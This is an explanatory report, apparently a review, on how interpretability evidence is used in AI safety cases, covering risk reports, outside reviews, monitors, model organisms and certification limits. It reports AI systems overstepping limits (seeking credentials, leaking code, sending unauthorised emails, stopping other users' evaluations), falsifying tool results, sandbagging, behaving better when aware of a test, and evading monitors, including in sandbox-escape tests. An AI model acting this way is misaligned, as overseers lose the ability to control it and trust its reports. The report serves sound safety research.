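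Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions both hold, and each holds on one input in 1,000. Assuming independence, a heuristic estimate of the probability that both hold is one in a million. If someone points out that the same phrase triggers both, the estimate rises to one in 1,000. A proof would never need such a correction, but without information about how the conditions are related, it could guarantee only that the probability is at most one in 1,000.

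Such an estimator is allowed to make mistakes, so it needs some standard of quality. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate. The paper tries to make this requirement precise and finds obstacles to building an accurate estimator that meets it for two problems.

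In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more measurable goal of estimating a network's outputs better than running it on random inputs would, as it explains in *Competing with sampling*. The centre hopes that an estimate from the weights can cover behaviour that no sample happens to contain. The rule behind such "mechanistic" estimates, according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what one has seen.

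The most substantial result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Their method estimates the average output of an MLP, a plain feedforward network, over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any of them. For a single ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output can be calculated directly as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. For a whole network, the method works forward layer by layer, tracking the means and covariances of the activations and, if more accuracy is needed, higher-order terms that measure how far their joint distribution is from normal.

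This works well in wide random networks, because each neuron adds up many small contributions and its input is nearly normal. For width $n$ and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, while the new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a small enough $\varepsilon$, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient in networks with four. In networks with eight, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

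The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. For events with a probability of around two in a million, the typical error was under 30%. Running that many random inputs would have a 99% chance of never producing such an event.

All these networks had random weights. The theorem's guarantee is also an average over random weights, so it does not cover trained weights. Training can create the kind of dependence between neurons that the method ignores. *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on language models, in which methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but the team has since moved to simpler networks.

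Progress on trained networks is much more limited. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters, a short calculation from the weights gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The centre's researchers think they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters. After substantial effort on one with 432 parameters, they still cannot estimate its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by sampling.

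The 432-parameter network also shows why knowing a suitable algorithm is not enough. The researchers worked out what several of its neurons compute and used what they learned to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.

For larger models, the centre plans to give the estimator "advice" about the structure that training adds, and to update that advice as training proceeds. It considers this necessary because cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. A record of the training might still help, but an auditor who receives only the finished weights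 would not have one.

Nobody has yet shown how to find or encode such advice for a non-trivial trained network, and *Returning to ARC* describes current models as having trillions of parameters. The post also reports that Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

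### The distance to a language model

Even a model with only one trillion parameters would be far larger than any of these networks.

| Method | Largest network in the main experiments | Parameters | How many times larger a trillion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs (Gross and colleagues) | Transformer that finds the largest of four numbers | 8,320 | 120 million |
| Certified circuits (Hadad and colleagues) | Traffic-sign classifier | 273,000 | 3.7 million |
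| Heuristic estimates, random weights (Wu and colleagues) | Twelve hidden layers of 256 neurons | 852,000 | 1.2 million |
| Heuristic estimates, trained weights (*AlgZoo*) | Recurrent network that finds the second-largest of three numbers | 32 | 31 billion |

Faster computers alone would not close these gaps. A compact proof for a deeper network has more places where small errors can accumulate, and the heuristic method loses accuracy with depth even when the weights are random. In 2026, AIcrowd and the Alignment Research Center ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks, with settings such as eight hidden layers.

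Bounds and estimates of performance also require an exact description of the inputs and a formula for success. The task of finding the largest of four numbers has both. For a language model, the inputs are whatever people type, and nobody has a formula that decides whether an answer is deceptive. The centre proposes to analyse the model through its weights but to learn the distribution of inputs from examples, since nobody has optimised what people type to fool an auditor. It has spent very little time on the formula for success.

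## How do AI developers' safety cases use interpretability evidence?

Developers who cite interpretability in a safety case treat it as one piece of evidence among many, because nobody has yet derived a useful proof about a large language model from an account of its mechanism. In documents from 2025 and 2026, they used it mostly to report that researchers had found no sign of a dangerous goal inside the model. They relied mainly on tests of what the model can do and monitoring of what it does.

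### The first proposals

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and co-authors proposed in *Safety Cases* that AI developers adopt a method already used in six British industries. They described four kinds of argument a developer can make: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument from inability needs only capability tests. Interpretability evidence matters more for the argument from trustworthiness, because a capable model might behave well in tests for the wrong reasons.

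The UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and its researchers built on these categories. One of their templates, by Goemans and co-authors, relies on capability tests to argue that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families that a safety case can draw on, but they doubt that a large network's behaviour can be traced to its parts, so this family provides little evidence about the models that matter most.

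Anthropic gave interpretability a larger role in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (November 2024), by Roger Grosse. ASL-4 is a tier in the company's safety policy for models more capable than any it then had. One of the three hypothetical arguments used a model's internal features to infer that the model was not planning sabotage. Another relied on containing the model, and the third on analysing the incentives its training created. Anthropic's risk reports since then rely much less on interpretability than the first argument did.

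### Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for obligations the company expected to take on. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the drafts and obtained further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025).

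Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly addresses what the company calls a dangerous coherent misaligned goal. A model with such a goal would pursue it flexibly across very different situations and take opportunities to conceal it, for instance by subtly misreporting research results until people trusted a safeguard that the model could later exploit. Anthropic made three claims against this possibility: its training methods were unlikely to produce such a goal, its assessment found no evidence of one, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide one from that assessment. Anthropic considered no single claim sufficient.

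Interpretability evidence enters the argument in four places.

| Internal evidence | What Anthropic infers from it |
|---|---|
| A "limited" study of the internals of recent models such as Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier models were not patiently hiding a goal, so a similar new model probably isn't either |
| Interpretability investigations of Opus 4.6 | Together with simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing: no evidence of a dangerous coherent goal |
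| Interpretability tools, alongside behaviour in pilot use | The model's awareness of being tested did not hide important problems |
| Exploratory interpretability investigations of Opus 4.6 | The model could not have undermined the assessment |

The study of Opus 4.5 addresses a gap in Anthropic's safety argument. Anthropic argues that people used its earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that a coherent bad goal would probably have produced warning signs. But a model with such a goal might have done nothing suspicious for months to avoid getting caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely in current models, mainly because it would expect to have seen less careful failures first. It cites the evidence from Opus 4.5's internals as further reassurance. The conclusion about Opus 4.6 therefore also depends on how closely that model resembles Opus 4.5.

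Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model has the same structure. It lists the exploratory interpretability work under the claim that the model could not undermine its assessment, alongside evidence such as exercises with model organisms and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

Interpretability is a minor part of the case, judging by the space it gets. Only one of the 16 main findings that Anthropic reproduces from its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 mentions interpretability tools. Most of the others concern what the model did or wrote. For example, it sometimes sent emails without authorisation or falsified the results of tools that had failed. When explicitly told to, it was also much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic found this concerning but not serious enough to undermine its other conclusions.

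Anthropic used all this evidence to rule out a dangerous coherent goal "with high but not perfect confidence". It was less sure about context-dependent misalignment, meaning a harmful goal that appears only in narrow situations. It knew of no way to rule out such behaviour in untested scenarios, and it expected backdoors planted through poisoned training data to be especially hard to catch. A rule like the one about savings ending in 4417 would belong to this category. Anthropic also admitted that Vending-Bench 2, a test with a different purpose, had revealed mildly concerning behaviour that its main alignment assessment had not led it to expect.

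The rest of the argument relies on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic claims that Opus 4.6 has only a limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to carry out long, complex plans. With monitoring and security measures in place, it would therefore be hard for the model to act on a harmful goal that the assessment had missed.

The next report covered February to July 2026, and in it Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, none of which mentions interpretability by name. One of them is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally, and unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it:

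- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately bad training processes make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they would not all fail together. A model that conceals its goals well would leave a clean record in use and also pass the assessment, which would weaken two of these reasons at once. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

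### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) shows how interpretability can help with evaluation awareness, a problem that ordinary testing cannot easily solve. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers found internal representations associated with this recognition, suppressed them and repeated the tests. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, and they inferred that some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.

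Suppressing a representation inside a model and measuring the change in its behaviour gives stronger evidence than a report that researchers saw nothing suspicious. The size of the change is harder to interpret, because the suppression can disturb other behaviour too.

Anthropic used evidence from Claude Mythos Preview's internals to interpret incidents such as the model searching the memory of running programs for credentials, publishing a user's confidential code, and stopping every user's evaluations when someone asked it to end only one. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and tools that describe activations in words. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial guide to the system card, they found active features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation. The model's actions alone could also be explained by clumsiness, but these features suggest that it represented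 what it was doing as concealment. Here interpretability adds to the reasons for concern about a model, while in the risk reports it mostly provides reassurance.

### Google DeepMind's inability case and OpenAI's monitors

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and co-authors at Google DeepMind built a safety case against scheming that needs no evidence from activations. A scheming model secretly pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. They argued that a model could do serious harm this way only if it could get around oversight and reason about itself and its situation. They wrote five tests of the first ability and eleven of the second, and inferred that a model that fails them is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. None of the leading models they tested showed worrying levels of either ability.

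An argument that a model is unable to cause harm doesn't depend on the model's goals, so it still holds if a probe misses a sincere or well-hidden goal. But it stops working once the model passes the tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer then needs another argument, which has to be about the model's goals or the safeguards around the model.

Stephen Barrett of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce led an external review of the DeepMind case, published in April 2026. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the case and the review to work through a decision at a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of their software. Before its safety case could rely on oversight of the agent's code, the company had to account for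 the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim was still in force, and code already inside robots that customers had bought. A developer's argument about a model in general does not resolve any of these issues. Barrett and colleagues add that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which frontier developers do not currently make available.

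OpenAI has used a different kind of evidence, the model's written reasoning. For the GPT-5 system card (August 2025), it used a monitor to look for signs of deception in the reasoning behind a sample of responses to real users. The monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% from the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI inferred that the new model deceives users less often. This inference holds only if both models are equally likely to mention their deception in their reasoning, because the figure would also fall if the new model deceived just as often but mentioned it less.

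### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's March review of the report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) is the most useful outside judgement of how much this evidence supports. METR mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened. For public evidence, METR used Anthropic's documents, outside research and its own measurements, including estimates of how long a software task each model can complete.

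In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

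As with a deception probe that flags nothing, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the assessment might miss a dangerous goal. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous goal and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5% if the assessment would detect such a goal 90% of the time, but only to about 4% if it would detect it 20% of the time.

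Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators more access.

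If METR is right about why the risk was low, neither interpretability nor other evidence about the models' goals contributed much to the conclusion. That is tolerable while models are too limited to do catastrophic harm. As they become more capable, a safety case has to rely more on evidence about their goals, which METR found to be the weakest part of Anthropic's case.

### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

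Developers have managed with modest interpretability evidence partly because recent models write out much of their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Anthropic used this reasoning as evidence repeatedly in its February case. It reported no sign that the written reasoning hid other reasoning, and said that none of the model's known misbehaviour involved an apparent attempt to deceive a monitor with access to the reasoning. It conceded, however, that its tools for checking whether written reasoning is faithful were still limited.

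In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. The best models increasingly solve hard problems without writing any reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a program), recent models evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

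These results bear directly on Anthropic's argument in its February safety case that the harm from any goal the assessment had missed would be limited. That argument relied on Opus 4.6 being unable to do much complex reasoning without writing it out. Its successors may be able to, which would weaken both the argument and the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

Written reasoning also becomes less reliable if a grader sees it during training, and so does any explanation that training rewards for looking harmless. In a commentary on the August report titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz highlights a section on this problem and says the models' reasoning was exposed to "quite a lot" of grading pressure.

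### Disagreement about what a safety case should contain

Specialists in older kinds of safety engineering object to the timing of AI safety cases as well as the quality of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers start too late. A developer trains a model, looks for problems and calls the model safe to release because it found none. A good safety case for an aircraft includes test results, but it also depends on decisions that engineers made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm. Without such decisions behind it, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", the field's term for a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

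On this view, examining a finished model's activations is another late test, however good the tools become. Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider possible harms before development starts, for example when deciding whether to build an architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A developer who took that question seriously would be protecting readable reasoning, a source of evidence that the UK institute now finds is declining.

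The criticism fits Anthropic's reports only partly, because they discuss how training could produce a bad goal. In February, for example, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to examine every environment used for reinforcement learning and rate how strongly each one might encourage a model to seek power. The grader failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18 out of 100. This is evidence about the development process, which is the kind safety engineers want. But it is one AI model's judgement about the training of a closely related model, and Anthropic used it to support what its researchers already believed.

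Barrett and colleagues argue that writing a good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, but that AI can now generate much of the text and developers are in a hurry. They propose that the people who approve a model should have to demonstrate their understanding, meaning their grasp of the decision and its justification rather than the interpretability of the model.

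The proposal has two parts. An "Understanding Basis" records why the safety argument is coherent, how the evidence supports it, whether other sources agree, and which of the argument's simplifications are false but close enough to the truth for this decision. A "Personal Understanding Statement" sets out the case that one named person understands the matter well enough. That person must show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and must keep a register of what they do not understand.

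These rules would apply naturally to interpretability findings, since nearly every account of a circuit or feature is a simplification. An executive who approves a model partly because a probe found nothing would have to say what the probe could have missed and whether that matters for the release. Barrett and colleagues tried their method only on paper, on the robot scenario and on a published argument that advanced AI will cause human extinction. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests would distinguish an executive who understands the evidence from one who has rehearsed the answers.

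In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that safety cases are ready for anyone to verify. Cotra considers companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI too imprecise to confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether a model scores well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses and find ways to test them, rather than check a company's argument, and to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can.

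For interpretability, this would mean publishing what researchers searched for inside a model, which inputs they used, and how often the same search succeeded on models with known flaws. An outsider learns none of this from a statement that an investigation "found no evidence." Cotra accepts that companies' trade secrets will keep some evidence private. METR published an account of its methods, but not its prompts or code, when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

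## Which interpretability arguments in a safety case survive the theorems?

A safety case can contain five kinds of interpretability argument, and the theorems affect each kind differently. If researchers find a dangerous mechanism and confirm it by experiment, their conclusion mostly survives. The argument "We looked inside the model and found no dangerous goal" can make a flaw less probable, but only if someone has measured how often the search succeeds, and it proves nothing by itself.

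| Argument | Result that stands in the way | Missing premise | Evidence for the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| We found a dangerous mechanism | Spurious variables under swaps, 2026 | The network uses the mechanism in normal operation | The behaviour occurs without intervention and stops when researchers remove the mechanism |
| We looked and found none | Feature visualisation, 2024; uninformative explanations, 2026 | The search usually finds flaws of this kind | Detection rates on realistic model organisms |
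| This account explains the behaviour completely | Any algorithm matches any network, 2025 | Whatever the account leaves out cannot cause harm | A proof or certificate for all relevant inputs |
| This monitor will flag the behaviour | Unpredictable triggers, 2026, if the monitor sees only the prompt | The behaviour leaves a trace that the monitor recognises | Tests on misbehaviour that nobody used to build the monitor |
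| Internal evidence agrees with behavioural tests | The limit on what a tool can add to a model's answers, 2026 | The two kinds of evidence miss different flaws | Flaws that one kind catches and the other misses |

### Finding a dangerous mechanism

Suppose researchers find a neuron in the bank's model that fires when an applicant's savings end in 4417. They test an applicant with no income and savings of 4,417 dollars, and the model approves her. It refuses her if they change her savings to 4,418 dollars or set the neuron to zero. These results show that the model contains the planted rule.

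Most of the impossibility proofs construct a second model that has the same explanation but behaves differently. That second model doesn't matter here, because the researchers ran the bank's own model and saw what it does. Their claim is also much easier to establish than a claim of safety, because one bad approval is enough to prove it. Even if the researchers have misunderstood the neuron, the approval is real, and anyone with access to the model can reproduce it.

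The argument is weaker if its only evidence comes from interventions. Swapping activations can produce behaviour that a network never shows on its own, as when a change along one direction turned "is" into "are" for reasons unrelated to the subject's gender. Researchers can rule this out by finding an ordinary input that produces the behaviour. If they can't find one, they have good reason to keep looking, but they haven't yet shown that the model is dangerous.

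Finding a dangerous mechanism is a reason not to release a model, so a developer arguing for release can use the finding only indirectly. She might remove the mechanism and say that the flaw is gone, but this is a claim of absence, since another part of the network may implement the same rule. Or she might point to a mechanism that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. An experiment can show that this mechanism exists and works on the requests tested, but not that it works on every dangerous request.

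### Finding nothing

In the terms of Lee and colleagues, who distinguish safety arguments partly by their logic, "we looked and found none" fails as a deduction but can succeed as a statistical inference. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden flaw before the search, $s$ the search's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. If the search finds nothing,

$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,c}.$$

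With a prior probability of 5% and a specificity of 95%, the result depends heavily on the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Probability of a flaw if the search finds nothing | Probability of a flaw if the search flags one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55% | 49% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 24% |
| 5% (guessing) | 5% | 5% |

A search with 30% sensitivity is still useful when it flags something, because the probability of a flaw rises almost fivefold. When it finds nothing, the probability falls by only a quarter.

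This calculation is consistent with the worst-case theorems because $s$ here is an average over the flawed models that a developer might plausibly have produced. The 5% prior is assumed, since nobody knows the right figure for a real model. But the developer can report the effect of the search without choosing a prior, because with a sensitivity of 90%, a clean result divides the odds of a flaw by 9.5, whatever they were before.

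Researchers can measure the sensitivity by running the search on model organisms. Suppose they try thirty and find the planted flaw in every one. If the true sensitivity were 90%, this would happen about 4% of the time ($0.9^{30}$), so they can be 95% confident that the sensitivity is above 90%.

That confidence applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a real flaw would resemble them, and that the search does no better than guessing on other flaws. The overall sensitivity is then $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 47.5\%$, and a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 2.8%. Testing a thousand more organisms of the same kind would hardly help, because even if the search never missed a flaw like the planted ones, the probability of a flaw after a clean result would be 2.6%.

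### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Two studies from 2026 tested how much the result of a search depends on how researchers make the model organism. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also checked that the models rarely showed the quirk outside its intended context.

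They then searched for the quirks with four tools that read or change activations, including the logit lens, which translates a layer's activations into the words they would make the model predict. In most cases, the tools' success varied substantially with the training method, although the behaviour was the same. No training method consistently made detection easiest or hardest across quirks, tools and models. However, blending the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, often made it harder to find. Training a new model on the transcripts of a quirky one generally made the quirk much harder still to find.

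Thirty organisms may therefore provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials. If detection depended entirely on the training method and researchers had used only three methods, they would effectively have three observations. From three successes out of three, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the sensitivity is above 37%.

Planted flaws can be too hard to find as well as too easy. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that training a model on a narrow task can damage its other abilities. They examined 80 of the model organisms that Zhong and colleagues had released with *Pando*. These kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. One had learned to answer "yes" or "no" so thoroughly that it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, which made it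 harder to audit. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, most of the damage disappeared.

Across 19 organisms from the suite of Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So a damaged organism can make the logit lens look worse than it would on a healthy model. The sample is small and the correlation may have other causes, but it means researchers can't assume that detection rates on model organisms are always too optimistic.

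Wang and colleagues recommend checking that an organism still resembles the original model in knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations. If it doesn't, they average its weights with the original's until it does, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat. Developers would have much better evidence that a search can find real flaws if they tested it on organisms that pass these checks, used several methods to make them, and reported the detection rate for each method.

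Deception poses a further problem that better training methods may not solve. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Fine-tuning changes what a model does, but the new behavior may be a reflex rather than part of a plan.

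One of their examples is a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons deliberately, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsh wording. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether a deception detector should flag it.

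Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception. A perfect score on thirty trained reflexes doesn't show how a detector would perform on a model that plans. Smith and colleagues don't claim that detectors will fail, and a detector built from simple examples might well work on complex ones, as has often happened in machine learning.

### Explaining the behaviour completely

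If researchers could explain everything a model does, they wouldn't have to worry about what a search had missed. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), a post by the head of an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises the question of whether they would have to explain 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it.

An account that correctly predicts 99.9% of the bank's decisions could miss the planted rule and nine others as rare. For a safety case, this matters more than the 2025 theorem that any algorithm can match any network. The developer doesn't need to know which account is right if every account that fits implies the same safe behaviour on every input.

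One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* proposed running only the part of the model that researchers understand and discarding the rest. The claim would then be about a simpler network instead of the original, which is sensible if the simpler one works well enough. Another reader replied that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. A third objected that the "understood" part might carry behaviour nobody had noticed, for instance in the exact values of its activations.

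The premise that the unexplained part is harmless needs a bound on what that part can do. Compact proofs and certified circuits provide such bounds, but only for very small networks or tiny regions of inputs. For a large language model, a detailed account of one behaviour can be valuable evidence about it, but no current account can support a claim that the explanation is complete.

### Relying on a monitor

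A developer can also accept that a model may have a hidden flaw and argue that a monitor will detect the flaw as it takes effect. No theorem rules this out for monitors that read activations, since the cryptographic result on unpredictable triggers doesn't cover them.

Even a weak monitor can be useful if the model has to misbehave many times to cause harm. Suppose the harm requires twenty acts, and the monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one. If the detections are independent, the probability that all twenty acts go unnoticed is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%. But the detections may be far from independent. If the monitor catches every harmful act by 30% of flawed models and none by the rest, that probability is 70%. The probe's results on the model that favoured Bird Labs came close to this pattern.

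To support the monitor, a developer therefore needs detection rates for each kind of misbehaviour, measured on cases not used to build it. The developer also needs the false-alarm rate and enough staff to handle the alarms. A monitor that flags 1% of innocent steps will produce about 10,000 false alarms in a million steps. If people ignore most of these alarms, the monitor's measured sensitivity is a poor guide to how often anyone will stop the model.

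### Combining internal and behavioural evidence

Agreement between interpretability and ordinary testing is reassuring only if they don't make the same errors. Suppose a behavioural assessment and a search of the activations each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. If the prior probability of a flaw is 5%, one clean result lowers it to 1.6%. Two clean results lower it to 0.5% if their errors are independent. If both methods always miss the same flaws and raise the same false alarms, the second result leaves the probability at 1.6%.

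Researchers can check this on model organisms by counting the flaws that one method catches and the other misses. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical criterion for the same idea. Every observer divides the possible inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Adding an observer helps exactly when it can distinguish two inputs that no existing observer can.

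For example, one judge of mathematical solutions reads only the final answer, and a second reads only the reasoning. The first can't distinguish a valid solution from a flawed one with the same answer, but the second can because their reasoning differs. Adding a third judge who reads only the final answer wouldn't help distinguish such solutions, however carefully that judge reads.

Mahran also considers a model that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning. If the other sources are accurate and the evaluator checks them all for consistency, the model can hide only what none of them show. A probe can therefore help check the written reasoning, if the model can't shape the activations that the probe reads. Asking the model to explain itself in the same text gives the evaluator no independent source.

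Mahran proves that behaviour alone can't establish a lack of ability, which matters for arguments that a model is unable to cause harm. A capable model that exactly imitates a weaker one gives the same answers to every test, so an evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. This follows from the definition of exact imitation, but it means that a safety case has to assume the model is cooperating if it infers inability from behavioural tests.

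Changing a model's internals can sometimes reveal abilities that its answers don't show. Mahran discusses experiments in which Tice and co-authors (2025) added random noise to the weights of models they had told to underperform. Noise usually makes a model worse, but here scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and test, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability. There is much less evidence that this works on models that underperform without being told to.

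Mahran's result on interpretability itself adds less. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the network must represent them differently. If the readings are the same, the network may still represent the inputs differently, unless the probe loses no information about the activations. Any probe that reduces thousands of activations to one score does lose information, so the result confirms that a clean reading doesn't prove the probed property is absent, which simpler arguments had already made clear.

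The theory also describes which inputs a system can distinguish, not what goals it has. As Mahran acknowledges, a system that can copy its input distinguishes every input from every other. Language models can usually do this, so an auditor learns little by asking whether a model can distinguish a trigger from other text. She needs to know whether the model behaves differently when the trigger appears.

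### Can anyone certify alignment in general?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of the following properties:

- It is sound, so it never certifies a misaligned system.
- It is complete, so it never rejects an aligned one.
- It is tractable, so its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system.

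The paper's first theorem is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. It combines two known results. Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that every non-trivial question about behaviour is undecidable for systems that can simulate any computer program. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result strictly applies to them.

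The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems can give the same outputs on all of those but different outputs on others. This is the problem of the planted rule, and the argument is correct for an auditor who sees only outputs. But the proof assumes that the verdict depends only on those outputs, so it doesn't cover an auditor who reads the weights.

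Agarwal's example shows the difference. A model outputs 1 when its input $x$ is above a threshold $\theta$, and it counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. An auditor with access to $\theta$, the model's only parameter, can read it. Without access, she can run the model at $x = 0.05$, where an output of 1 means that $\theta$ is below 0.05. This test settles every case except $\theta = 0.05$. Agarwal derives a much larger gap by letting the definition of "aligned" change after the auditor has chosen her inputs.

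The paper's experiment doesn't demonstrate the second theorem either. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to give a high output throughout a certain region. A standard method for bounding outputs could certify only 49% of that region because its bounds were loose. The 32 ReLU units divide the two-dimensional input space into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece, so a computer can check the whole region exactly.

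Neither theorem adds much to what was known about interpretability. The one that applies to people who can read a model's weights is a worst-case result about computing time, and the one about missing evidence doesn't apply to them. Agarwal leaves open what one could guarantee by combining mechanistic interpretability with verification over limited regions. A developer also needs to certify only one model, so she can use an incomplete procedure and discard safe models that she can't certify with it. Agarwal is right that a safety claim should state which inputs it covers, what error it allows and what it leaves out.

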